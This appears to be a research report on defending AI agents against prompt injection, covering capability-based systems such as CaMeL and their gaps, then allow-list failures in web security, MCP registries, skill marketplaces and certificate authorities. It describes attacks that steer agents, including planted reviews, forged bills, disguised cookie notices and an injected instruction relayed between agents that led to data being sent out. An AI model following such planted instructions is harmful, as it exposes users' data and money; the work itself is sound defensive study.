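In the earlier example, a fraudster who received €4,200 a day for 11 days cost the company €46,200. If the permission to pay the fraudster expired after one day, the loss would be €4,200 even if nobody noticed. Expiry limits the loss only if the company checks again before it issues the next permission. If the fraudster has changed the account number in the company's own records, the system will issue a new permission for the wrong account every morning.

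In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built such expiry into PORTICO, a system for coding agents. For example, an agent might receive permission to edit a second file and lose it when the relevant tests pass. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended. A comparison system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them allowed all ten. The test is small and shows mainly that the mechanism works as designed.

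Capabilities could also reduce approval requests, which matters because people who see many requests stop reading them. The clerk would need to approve only actions outside the policy, not each website. Benchmarks that count completed tasks don't measure this benefit. An agent that completes fewer tasks but needs no supervision may save a company more time than one that completes more but has to be watched.

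### False content still misleads

Capabilities limit what a source can make the agent do, but they don't stop the agent from relying on false information. In the CaMeL example, the email can't choose the account but does supply the amount. If the supplier, or someone who has broken into its mailbox, writes €4,900 instead of €4,200, the agent will pay it unless the amount exceeds a limit or conflicts with a purchase order. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email can also cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The purchasing manager would then receive a properly authorized email with no useful content.

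The few attacks that get past these systems on AgentDojo are mostly of this kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested a system called TACIT, which blocked every attack but one. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. No rule had failed, since hotel reviews are public and the user may read them. The same text could cost the user money if the task were to choose a hotel.

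In another case, the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it as the document instructs, but the attacker has replaced the document. A tag can show that the bill came from a certain file, but not that the company owes the money. Garby and colleagues attacked their own agent, Randori, 1,296 times, and only two attacks succeeded, both of this type. They note that four independently built systems ran into one or both of these cases, and conclude that the cases are a limit of the whole approach.

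Planted web content can also steer an agent among the choices in its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for browsing usually include a step for closing cookie notices. The paper shows that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's website without leaving its plan. It also considers two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, and presents an attack designed against each.

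Defenders of capabilities can reply that these harms are smaller and easier to predict than those from a hijacked agent. A false review can distort a recommendation but can't make the agent send out the contents of a mailbox. A company can also decide which facts need a better source. It could accept an amount from any email but accept a new account number only after the clerk has phoned the supplier. FIDES can enforce such a rule by requiring a trusted source for the value itself.

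The reply is sound but incomplete, because it brings back the question of whom to believe. Someone has to decide that the company's records or a phone call count as a better source, either directly or through an allow-list or reputation system. Capabilities limit this judgment to sources whose information can do serious harm.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best if the privileged model can write the plan before anyone opens the email. Costa and colleagues define the tasks that allow this. Let *D* be the set of all possible contents of the data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that correctly complete the task when the contents are *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

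⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*.

"Forward the three latest emails to my manager" is a data-independent task, because the agent takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. "Deal with this morning's emails" is data dependent, because the right steps depend on what is in them. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks.

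Some of these tasks become manageable if the agent asks narrow questions. If the task is to schedule any meeting that an email requests, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the email requests one. The planning model receives only that answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model fill in the date and participants. A malicious email can create a false meeting, but nothing else. It can influence the plan by only one bit of information, and a company may decide to accept that risk.

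This requires the planner to foresee the many possibilities on a computer screen. Plans in Foerster and colleagues' system averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

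In one of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the available tools. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it was so general that whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. Attackers succeeded when the policies were off.

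Randori handles such tasks through deliberate exceptions. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planning model can mark certain untrusted values to accept, such as the payment details in a bill. Removing these exceptions reduced successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. However, the exceptions also mean that the agent will pay a forged bill.

For open-ended work, an agent could stop after reading and ask the user to approve the next stage of the plan. People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. But an attacker who can shape what the agent reads can also make the next stage look reasonable, so the protection would again depend on the user's judgment.

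### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantee holds only where the system tracks information correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter tags a value when a step changes it, but not when a secret causes the program to skip that step. An attacker could therefore learn something about a bank balance by seeing that an untagged value did not change. CaMeL also doesn't track its outer loop, which retries after an error. An attacker who can see whether a policy blocked an attempt learns one yes-or-no fact each time, so 27 attempts are enough to reveal an eight-digit balance.

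Flaws like these are hard to find by testing, so Garby and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. With the proof checker Lean, they showed that in their own interpreter, untrusted or secret data can't affect results it shouldn't, except by changing whether the program finishes. The proof allows for the deliberate exceptions, and it assumes that someone has tagged the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive actions.

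Tags can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The lead agent didn't follow the instruction, but included it in its message to the agent that handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a plan that included the extra email. It then sent the data out, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

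Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the 112 professional tasks, the extra protection lowered the two strongest models' scores by less than one percentage point. Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent in the chain follows the same rules. That is easy inside one company, but agents at a manufacturer and its suppliers would need a common standard and a reason to trust each other's tags.

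### Who writes the policies

All of these systems enforce rules that someone has to write. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that people must write all of CaMeL's policies for each setting before the agent starts work, based on its tools and data. The same is true of Progent, which also limits what an agent's tools can do. Progent's developers had released policies for four simulated agents, but the researchers had to write rules by hand for three others, which handled code, daily errands and shopping. For each task, PORTICO needs a written contract that states which permissions the agent may request and when they end.

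The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same enforcement software to apply two policies on AgentDojo. Both kept the rate of successful attacks below 1%, but the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the policy from FIDES and 62.5% under the other. A company that adopts a poorly fitting policy could lose nearly half of the tasks its agent would otherwise complete, with little extra safety.

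PACT automatically generates rules from the names and descriptions of tools, and these can serve as a first draft. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of inputs and correctly identified the source of 77.4% of values. If errors are independent, all three roles would be right for only about 66% of tools with three inputs. When a classification is uncertain, PACT blocks the action, so many of its mistakes stop legitimate work rather than compromise safety. But Fan and colleagues also found cases where it assigned a value too much trust, mainly when information passed from a web page to an email.

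It makes sense to divide the writing of rules according to who knows what. The account number is the sensitive detail in a payment tool for every customer, so one central author could write the rule for it once. Only the manufacturer knows which of its records are reliable and how large a payment needs a second signature, and only the clerk knows which invoice she wants to pay today. IntentCap reflects part of this division by taking destinations from the user's request and the form of an action from the tool's definition.

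The tool's maker is the obvious central author of its description, but a dishonest maker could label a message's recipient as ordinary content, which would let any web page choose who receives the message. A model vendor, a registry or the employer would have to check the description, and each of them faces the same pressures as the keeper of an allow-list.

Although there are fewer of these decisions, each one matters more. If an administrator wrongly approves a website, the agent trusts one bad source. If the author of a payment policy forgets to protect the account number, every email and web page the agent reads can supply a false one. If that author works for a vendor, every company that uses the policy has the same gap.

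## Does approving a source say enough about what it will do?

An administrator, a clerk or a group of trading partners usually approves a source by name, such as a website's domain or a connector's entry in a registry. The approval protects the company only if the name is a good guide to what the source will do later. Researchers have tested this for websites, MCP servers and skills, with mostly discouraging results, although some of the most striking figures make the problem look worse than it is.

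### When an approved site hosts something unsafe

The longest record comes from web browsers. Websites have long faced cross-site scripting, a problem much like prompt injection. An attacker gets text onto someone else's page, for example by posting a comment, and a flaw in the site makes visitors' browsers run the text as a program (a script). To limit the damage, the site's owner can use Content Security Policy, which gives the browser an allow-list of domains that may supply scripts. The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else, much as a gateway refuses an agent's requests to unlisted sites.

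In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google researchers tested how well these lists worked. They found 26,011 different policies in an index of about 106 billion web pages. An attacker who had found a flaw in the site could bypass 94.72% of them, using methods simple enough to automate.

The main reason was that 87.63% of the policies meant to stop script attacks also allowed scripts written directly into the page, not that the lists were bad. An attacker's text ends up in the page itself, so the list of domains made no difference in those policies. Many owners probably allowed such scripts because removing them would have meant rewriting much of the site.

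The 2,437 policies without such obvious holes are a fairer test of allow-lists. Attackers could still bypass 51.05% of them, and 41.65% listed at least one domain with something unsafe on it.

A site can be unsafe to approve without being malicious. Some sites offer a service that returns data as a small script and lets whoever requests it choose part of the code. Others host AngularJS, a popular programming library that can turn text on a page into working code. An attacker can use either one to run code through an approved domain, but neither endangers the site that offers it, so the site's owner has no reason to remove it.

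Of the 15 domains that appeared most often on the lists, 14 hosted something of this kind. Twelve of them made any list that included them ineffective, and the other two did so only if the policy also had a certain weak setting. Several belonged to Google. A reviewer who asked whether the companies behind these domains were honest could reasonably have approved them all, and the lists would still have failed.

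Agents face the same problem with any approved service that lets outsiders store files, publish pages or open accounts. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how security researchers got around an agent's default list in January 2026 through an approved service that was open to anyone.

Longer lists are riskier, for the same reason that at least one of 300 employees was likely to approve a malicious connector. If each approved site independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of hosting something an attacker can use, the chance that at least one does is 46% for 12 sites, the median length in the Google study. For the manufacturer's forty suppliers and one bank, it is 88%. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the same pattern in real policies: very short lists were fairly safe, but long ones rarely were. Removing the unsafe features from a few popular sites would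 have helped little. Attackers could bypass 68% of all policies using only the ten domains most useful to them, but if those ten had been fixed, they could still have bypassed 66% using the remaining domains.

### Approving each script instead of each site

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that owners of complex sites could not keep such lists secure, and proposed approving individual scripts instead. Each time the site sends a page, it generates a random, single-use token, includes it in the policy and attaches it to every script the owner put on the page. The browser runs only scripts that carry the token. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the token, so the browser ignores the script even if it comes from a trusted domain.

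Approved scripts often load other scripts, which don't carry the token. The researchers added a setting, "strict-dynamic", that extends a script's approval to any scripts it loads. They tried it on a Google Maps service with four million monthly users. The service's allow-list had needed five major changes in 2015 and had grown to 15 long entries, at least one of them unsafe. After the switch to tokens, the policy needed no changes up to the time of the study.

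If an attacker can influence the address from which a token-approved script loads another script, the attacker's script inherits the approval. A list would at least have restricted where that script could come from. A site can use both protections by sending the browser two policies. A central security team then decides which domains are acceptable, developers approve individual scripts, and a script runs only if it passes both checks.

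Later studies found more problems with lists of names. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used archived copies of 10,000 popular websites to track their security policies from 2012 to 2018. Of 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 (13%) at some point trusted a domain that had expired, contained an obvious typing error or pointed to a private network address. Anyone can register an expired or mistyped domain and inherit its trust. One such error stayed on the list of the credit-reporting company Experian for seven months.

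Script policies were also hard to maintain. Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 and took until March 2018 to settle on one that restricted scripts to a limited set of sites. Of 449 websites that tested a script policy in a mode that only reports violations, 130 went on to enforce one.

Sites have been slow to adopt tokens, and many have used them incorrectly. Among the sites in Roth and colleagues' sample that restricted scripts in 2018, 5% used tokens. *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) found tokens on 2,271 (23%) of the 10,034 popular sites that had a policy in 2022. But 598 of those 2,271 sites sent the same token more than once, often because a cache, which stores copies of pages to save time, delivered an old copy. An attacker who has seen a repeated token can copy it.

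Report URI sells monitoring for these policies. Its *ten years of web security* (2026) found tokens in 24.7% of 170,057 policies in June 2026, while 46.8% still allowed scripts written into the page. The two groups may overlap, because browsers ignore that permission when a policy also has a token. The studies sampled different sites, so the trend is approximate. Still, most policies lack the better form of approval ten years after Google's researchers proposed the change.

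These studies show that many lists would not have stopped an attacker who had already found a flaw in the site, but they do not measure how often such attacks happened.

### When an approved source changes

Even a thorough reviewer learns only what a source is like on the day of the review. The source can later change what it offers or does while keeping its approved name, which is called silent drift.

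In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured drift in the public registry of MCP servers. The August 2026 census covered all 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each server's description, the software packages listed for installation and its internet address across successive versions. Kraishan counted a change as silent if the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers did not.

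Servers with only one version have no earlier version to compare, so the published percentages exclude them. The last column gives the same counts as percentages of the whole registry.

| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers with several versions | Share of all 21,643 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the server advertised | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| Something, silently | 40.6% | 16.7% |
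| The host that received the agent's requests | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Most silent changes reworded a description, and a better description isn't a threat. The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more. If the manufacturer's accounting connector were one of them, the agent would keep using it under its old name while sending invoices to a computer nobody at the company had reviewed. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects most were routine. But neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either.

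The census also can't detect the most important kind of drift, a change in what a server's tools can do, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A connector that could only read invoices last week could become able to pay them, and the registry wouldn't show it.

Among servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared. A company that reviews a new server in its first week may therefore have to review it again almost at once.

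*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) suggests that the same registry is more stable, based on 120 snapshots taken over 89 days, up to late July 2026. About three-quarters of the entries never changed in that time, and only 11.9% of those present at the start of a 30-day period changed within it. Over the full 89 days, the figure was about 19%, close to the 21% inferred from the census for the whole registry. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

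Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most works badly. A reviewer who rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Most of the servers that changed had not changed before, and about half of all description changes came from newly listed servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole registry.

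Kraishan also tested whether users can rely on visible signs of quality. A scanner searched the source code of 14,353 servers for dangerous patterns, such as accepting connections from anyone without a password. It found at least one serious problem in 11.1% of them, or about 7.6% after a correction for false alarms. A server's number of GitHub stars, the usual measure of popularity, had almost no correlation with its number of problems.

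When Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age, the more popular ones were slightly less likely to have serious findings. But popular servers tend to contain more code, which creates more chances for a problem. Serious findings appeared in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, and the highest rate was 18.6%, in the second-least popular tenth. A company that picks the connector with the most stars therefore has only weak evidence that it is safe.

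Silent drift was a stronger warning sign, as servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that the silent changes and the serious findings may both come from careless development. If so, a server's record of changes could help a reviewer decide which code to read first, though it wouldn't show that a particular change was dangerous.

A source can also change when someone else takes over its name. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to code in seven abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have claimed the former owners' account names and supplied new code to anyone who installed the skills. Users had downloaded one of the skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent a takeover.

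### Approving the content instead of the name

A company can guard against drift by approving only one exact version of a connector, identified by a hash of its files. This is called content-pinned approval. If the files change, the agent keeps using the old version or stops using the connector until someone approves the new version. Anthropic's review process for skills and older allow-lists for ordinary programs already work much like this. Kraishan recommends that agent software also record which host a server runs on and ask for new consent if the server moves to another host.

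The extra work depends on how much a reviewer must read after each change. Suppose the manufacturer uses 30 MCP servers that change as often as the registry's average. Bharti found that about 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, so the company would face about 160 changes a year. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read what is new each time, the reviews would take 40 hours a year. If every change requires a full four-hour review, they would take 640 hours, about a third of a full-time job. The company could avoid much of this work by choosing servers that rarely change.

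Pinning works better for some sources than others. A company can pin a skill or a program that runs on its own computers. If a connector runs on its maker's computers, the company can pin the host and the tool descriptions, but the maker can still change the tools' code. Pinning a page of exchange rates or a supplier's mailbox makes no sense, because the agent reads them to learn what is new.

### SolarWinds

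Approving a supplier also doesn't prevent attackers from using it against its customers. The best-known case is SolarWinds, a Texas company that sold a program called Orion, which large organizations used to monitor their networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the company's systems and added hidden code to Orion's updates. SolarWinds distributed these updates with its valid digital signature starting in March 2020, and estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed them.

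The intruders used this access selectively. The White House said in February 2021 that they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first of these updates.

The update came from the genuine supplier, had a real signature, and was for a product that customers had chosen. An allow-list that identified Orion by its publisher would have accepted it automatically. An allow-list of exact versions would have held it for approval, but a reviewer would have had little reason to refuse. The hidden code waited up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, so a few days of testing would probably have revealed nothing.

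Pinning would mainly have delayed updates. Customers who wait months to update avoid some malicious releases, but they also go without fixes for flaws that attackers already know about. That is why Australia's Essential Eight includes prompt updates as well as application control.

An allow-list that restricted the Orion servers' connections would have worked better. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later agreed that a firewall blocking all of the servers' outgoing internet connections would have neutralized the malware, and said this had worked at some organizations. It cautioned that others might need those connections and that the measure wouldn't stop every kind of intrusion. Where blocking worked, it protected organizations by limiting what Orion could do after it was approved. Task-by-task capabilities limit agents in the same way.

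### How well vetting works

Reviewers can't read every skill on a large marketplace, so operators rely on automated scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, at the end of May 2026. The researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

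VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus programs on a skill's files and flagged 7.7% of the skills. A second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in the code and text, such as exposed passwords, and flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the actions in a skill's instructions and how much access they require, partly by using a language model. It flagged 48.7%.

Three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills, but all three agreed on only 468, or 0.69% of all skills scanned. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. The overlap could not have exceeded 6.6% of all skills, because the pattern scanner flagged only that many. If the scanners' results had been unrelated, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills by chance, so they agreed only a little more often than chance would predict.

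Some disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. An antivirus program may recognize a known password stealer but miss a paragraph that tells the agent to email every invoice to an outside address. SkillSpector might do the opposite. A flag also doesn't mean that a skill is malicious. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score because of the access it needs, but the marketplace judged it clean.

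A language model reached nearly all of the marketplace's final verdicts after considering the scanners' results and other information. The final verdict was "clean" for 61.9% of skills, "suspicious" for 37.8% and "malicious" for 0.3%, or 206 skills. No scanner had flagged 50 of those 206. SkillSpector flagged only 14, but it had no result for the other 192, so the low count is weak evidence about its accuracy. No person checked the verdicts for the published data, and the model may have made mistakes.

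No simple rule based on these flags works well for a marketplace. If ClawHub blocked every skill with a flag, it would lose more than half of its catalogue and still let through 50 of the 206 skills it considers malicious. If it required all three flags before blocking a skill, it would block fewer than 1% of skills and miss most of those 206. Checking every flagged skill by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 5,900 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person, and one in every 228 skills checked would have a "malicious" verdict.

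Marketplaces also differ widely in the share of skills they report as flagged. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They compared the marketplaces' own results with those of two scanners they ran themselves, one made by Cisco and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace's own scanning | 46.8% | 23% | 6% |
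| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% | – |

ClawHub looks twice as dangerous as Skills.sh by its own figures, but Cisco's scanner gives nearly the same result for both. Much of the apparent difference between marketplaces therefore comes from how they scan, and a company that chose the marketplace with the fewest flags might only be choosing the one with the least sensitive scanner.

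The researchers then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as risky, and had a language model compare each one with the rest of its project. A command that looks alarming on its own may make sense in a project for managing servers. Of the 2,887 skills compared, only 15 (0.52%) came from projects that looked suspicious.

The other 99.48% were not necessarily safe. The model mainly assessed whether the surrounding project looked legitimate, and a legitimate project can contain a harmful skill. It also read only short extracts of each project. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and considered all of them harmless, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of harmful projects as high as 15%. The check also excluded ClawHub, which hosts skills without the surrounding project and had the highest share of flags.

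Koc and colleagues cite an earlier audit by the security firm Koi Research, which found that 341 among 2,857 skills on ClawHub (12%) were malicious, including programs that stole passwords. The share may have since fallen as the marketplace grew and removed bad skills, or the audit and the later verdicts may have used different standards.

The difference matters a lot to a company that wants to use skills from a marketplace. If it installs 20 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is about 10% when 0.5% of skills are malicious, and 92% when 12% are. Companies don't choose skills at random, but the current evidence is of little help in choosing well.

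### Approving exact public addresses

Approval works better when the question is narrower. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that tests only whether opening a particular address could give away the user's data, not whether the website is trustworthy.

Limiting an agent to a list of trusted sites doesn't fully stop it from leaking private data inside a web address, because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. An agent can start at an approved domain and end up at an attacker's. OpenAI also argues that a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

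OpenAI therefore keeps an index of public web addresses. It collects them much as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, a program checks whether that exact address is in the index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation.

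Suppose the invoice agent needs to read a packaging supplier's public contact page. The page's address is in the index, so the agent can open it even if nobody at the manufacturer has reviewed the supplier. If a malicious email contains an instruction to open an address on the same site with last month's bank balance added to the end, that address won't be in the index. An allow-list of domains would allow both requests or block both.

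The check covers only data sent in the address itself. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. The supplier's contact page could still list a fraudster's bank account. A page's content can also change while its address stays in the index, so the check doesn't protect against drift.

Some data can still leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that an agent's choice of which public pages to visit can reveal small amounts of information. The researcher also warns that the protection works only if every team at OpenAI remembers to build it into its product. Earlier safeguards were missing from some of ChatGPT's apps.

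### What would settle the question

The studies of drift and vetting measure changes and warning signs, but not how often approved sources harm the companies that use them. The most useful missing figure is the difference in incident rates between name-based and content-pinned approval.

An experiment could assign companies at random to one method or the other and follow them for a year. Researchers would record how many compromises came through approved sources, how long each went unnoticed and how much work the reviews took. They would also have to count attacks that exploited old flaws in pinned versions, because otherwise pinning would look safer than it is.

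An experiment to test whether pinning prevents more incidents than name-based approval would have to be large. If 1% of companies with name-based approval had an incident each year and pinning halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a major vendor or registry could organize a trial of that size.

Registries could learn much of this from their own records. For every connector or skill that turned out to be malicious, they could check whether it was already harmful when users first approved it or became harmful in a later version. Pinning can help only with the second group. If 70% of harmful connectors became harmful after approval, pinning could prevent at most 70% of those incidents, and fewer if reviewers approved some of the bad updates, as they probably would have with SolarWinds. If the share were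 only 10%, companies would do better to spend their time on the first review and on limiting what an approved source can do.

Companies could test how many bad updates reviewers would approve by planting harmless imitations among real updates. One might add a payment function to a read-only connector, and another might move the connector to a new host. If reviewers caught most of these at 15 minutes per update, pinning 30 connectors would be a good use of 40 hours a year. If they approved nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts, pinning would only delay most attacks.

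## What happens when the approving authority is compromised or careless

A reviewer who misjudges an update lets in one bad source, but intruders who take over the approving organization can let in anything they like, and a careless organization can do similar harm by accident. The web has the longest public record of such failures because browsers have relied since the 1990s on certificate authorities (CAs), central approvers whose signatures make browsers accept that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website.

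### How a browser checks a website

Suppose the invoice agent opens the packaging supplier's website to check a phone number. Like a PGP user, the supplier has a private key and a matching public key. An authority has already checked that the supplier controlled the domain, for example by asking it to add a certain code to the domain's address records, and signed a certificate containing the domain and the public key.

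When the agent's browser connects, the site sends this certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser then follows a chain of signatures. The authority's rarely used root key has signed a certificate for an intermediate key, and that key has signed the supplier's certificate. The browser accepts the site if the chain ends at an authority in its root store, the list of authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain one, and many other programs use copies of Mozilla's.

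In the basic design, any authority in the store can vouch for any site. The supplier may have chosen a careful authority, but the browser would also accept a certificate for the supplier's domain from the most careless one. Every site is therefore only as secure as the weakest authority allows. If a store contains 100 authorities and each independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year (invented figures), the chance of at least one failure that year is 63%.

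The design has the drawbacks of both arrangements in the earlier example of a malicious connector. Any of its many approvers might make a mistake, as with the 300 employees, and a single mistake can affect everyone, as with the central reviewer.

The harm a certificate authority can do doesn't depend on how many certificates it issues. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, six organizations issue almost 99% of certificates, while Fina, a Croatian authority, issues less than 0.00002% and has about 201 unexpired certificates. Yet Microsoft's root store accepts Fina, so a false Fina certificate for any bank could deceive people who use Windows and Edge. Chrome, Firefox and Safari don't accept Fina's certificates.

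To use a false certificate, an attacker must also get the victim's browser to connect to the attacker's computer instead of the real site. Someone who controls a network, or the address records that direct traffic, can do this.

### DigiNotar

The best-documented failure happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority with about 50 employees. The security company Fox-IT began investigating on 30 August 2011 and published its interim findings six days later. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, gives this sequence:

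- **17 June:** The intruders left their first known traces.
- **10 July:** They created a false certificate covering Google's sites, including Gmail.
- **19 July:** A routine daily check at DigiNotar found 128 false certificates. By 29 July, the company had found and revoked 333.
- **4 August:** Use of the Google certificate from 10 July, which DigiNotar had missed, rose sharply.
- **27 August:** The false certificate came to light after Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it in a Google forum.
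- **29 August:** DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 19:09.

The intruders created 531 false certificates, including ones for Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. DigiNotar had put its certificate servers in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but staff could reach them over the office network. All the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and password gave access to them all, and the password was weak enough for a program to guess. Investigators found no antivirus software on the servers they examined.

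DigiNotar discovered the break-in through its daily check after 32 days, sooner than in some later cases. But the company could revoke only the certificates it knew about. Its records lacked the serial number of the Google certificate, and someone had deleted log entries on several servers. Fox-IT had no indication of more than 531 false certificates but could not rule out others.

The missing records also made the normal check for revoked certificates ineffective. A browser could send a certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returned "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The server normally returned "good" for any number not in its records, so it worked like a blocklist that couldn't include certificates created in secret. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every number not in its records, which in effect turned the blocklist into an allow-list.

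Investigators used the same server's log to estimate the scale. Between 4 and 29 August, the server received requests to check the false Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. A sample of the others consisted mainly of relays that hide a user's location. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people may share an address, one person may use several, and software that doesn't check for revocation is left out.

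The attackers could have copied the cookies that keep people logged in to Google, and those cookies would still work after the certificate was revoked. Fox-IT therefore advised everyone in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords.

Chrome had caught the false certificate because Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the browser. Other companies' sites had no such protection. If the attackers had used false certificates only for Skype and Facebook, Chrome would have accepted them and the attack might have lasted longer. DigiNotar had known about the intrusion since July but had not made it public.

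Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their root stores around 29 August. Apple updated its Mac computers on 9 September but did not update iPhones until 13 October. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

### Later failures

Symantec and Entrust lost browsers' trust through carelessness. In 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, after it failed to supervise partner companies that issued certificates on its behalf. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces Entrust's repeated problems to 2020. In both cases, outsiders had reported individual faults for years before browser makers acted, so neither case has a single date of detection.

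Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina issued between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website addresses. Cloudflare had not authorized any of them and learned about them from outsiders in September 2025, about a year and a half after Fina issued the first one. Fina told iTnews that the certificates came from internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

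A more serious case came to light on 17 October 2026, when a researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Markovic (2026) writes in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that this would take less than a second. Anyone with one of these keys could impersonate any website to software that still trusted the corresponding certificate.

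The weak keys dated from 30 April 2025, when eMudhra held a formal procedure to create new keys. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's preliminary explanation that staff rehearsed exporting the new keys and importing them again because some customers wanted keys stored in Europe or the United States. A faulty script produced a second, weak set under the same labels as the originals, and staff used the weak set by mistake. Sectigo, a much larger authority, then added its own signature. Everyone involved had relied on a label that stayed the same while the key behind it changed. A company that approves a connector by name also relies on a label that can stay the same while the connector behind it changes.

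Mozilla Bugzilla (2025) records that Sectigo contacted eMudhra on 5 June 2025 about invalid signatures from six of eMudhra's intermediate authorities. eMudhra had signed lists of revoked certificates with the wrong keys. This may have been an early sign of the same mix-up, but Mozilla closed the case as fixed, and the weak keys stayed in use for another 16 months.

| Failure | Start | Discovery | Time unnoticed |
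|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's false Google certificate | 10 July 2011 | 27 August 2011 | 48 days |
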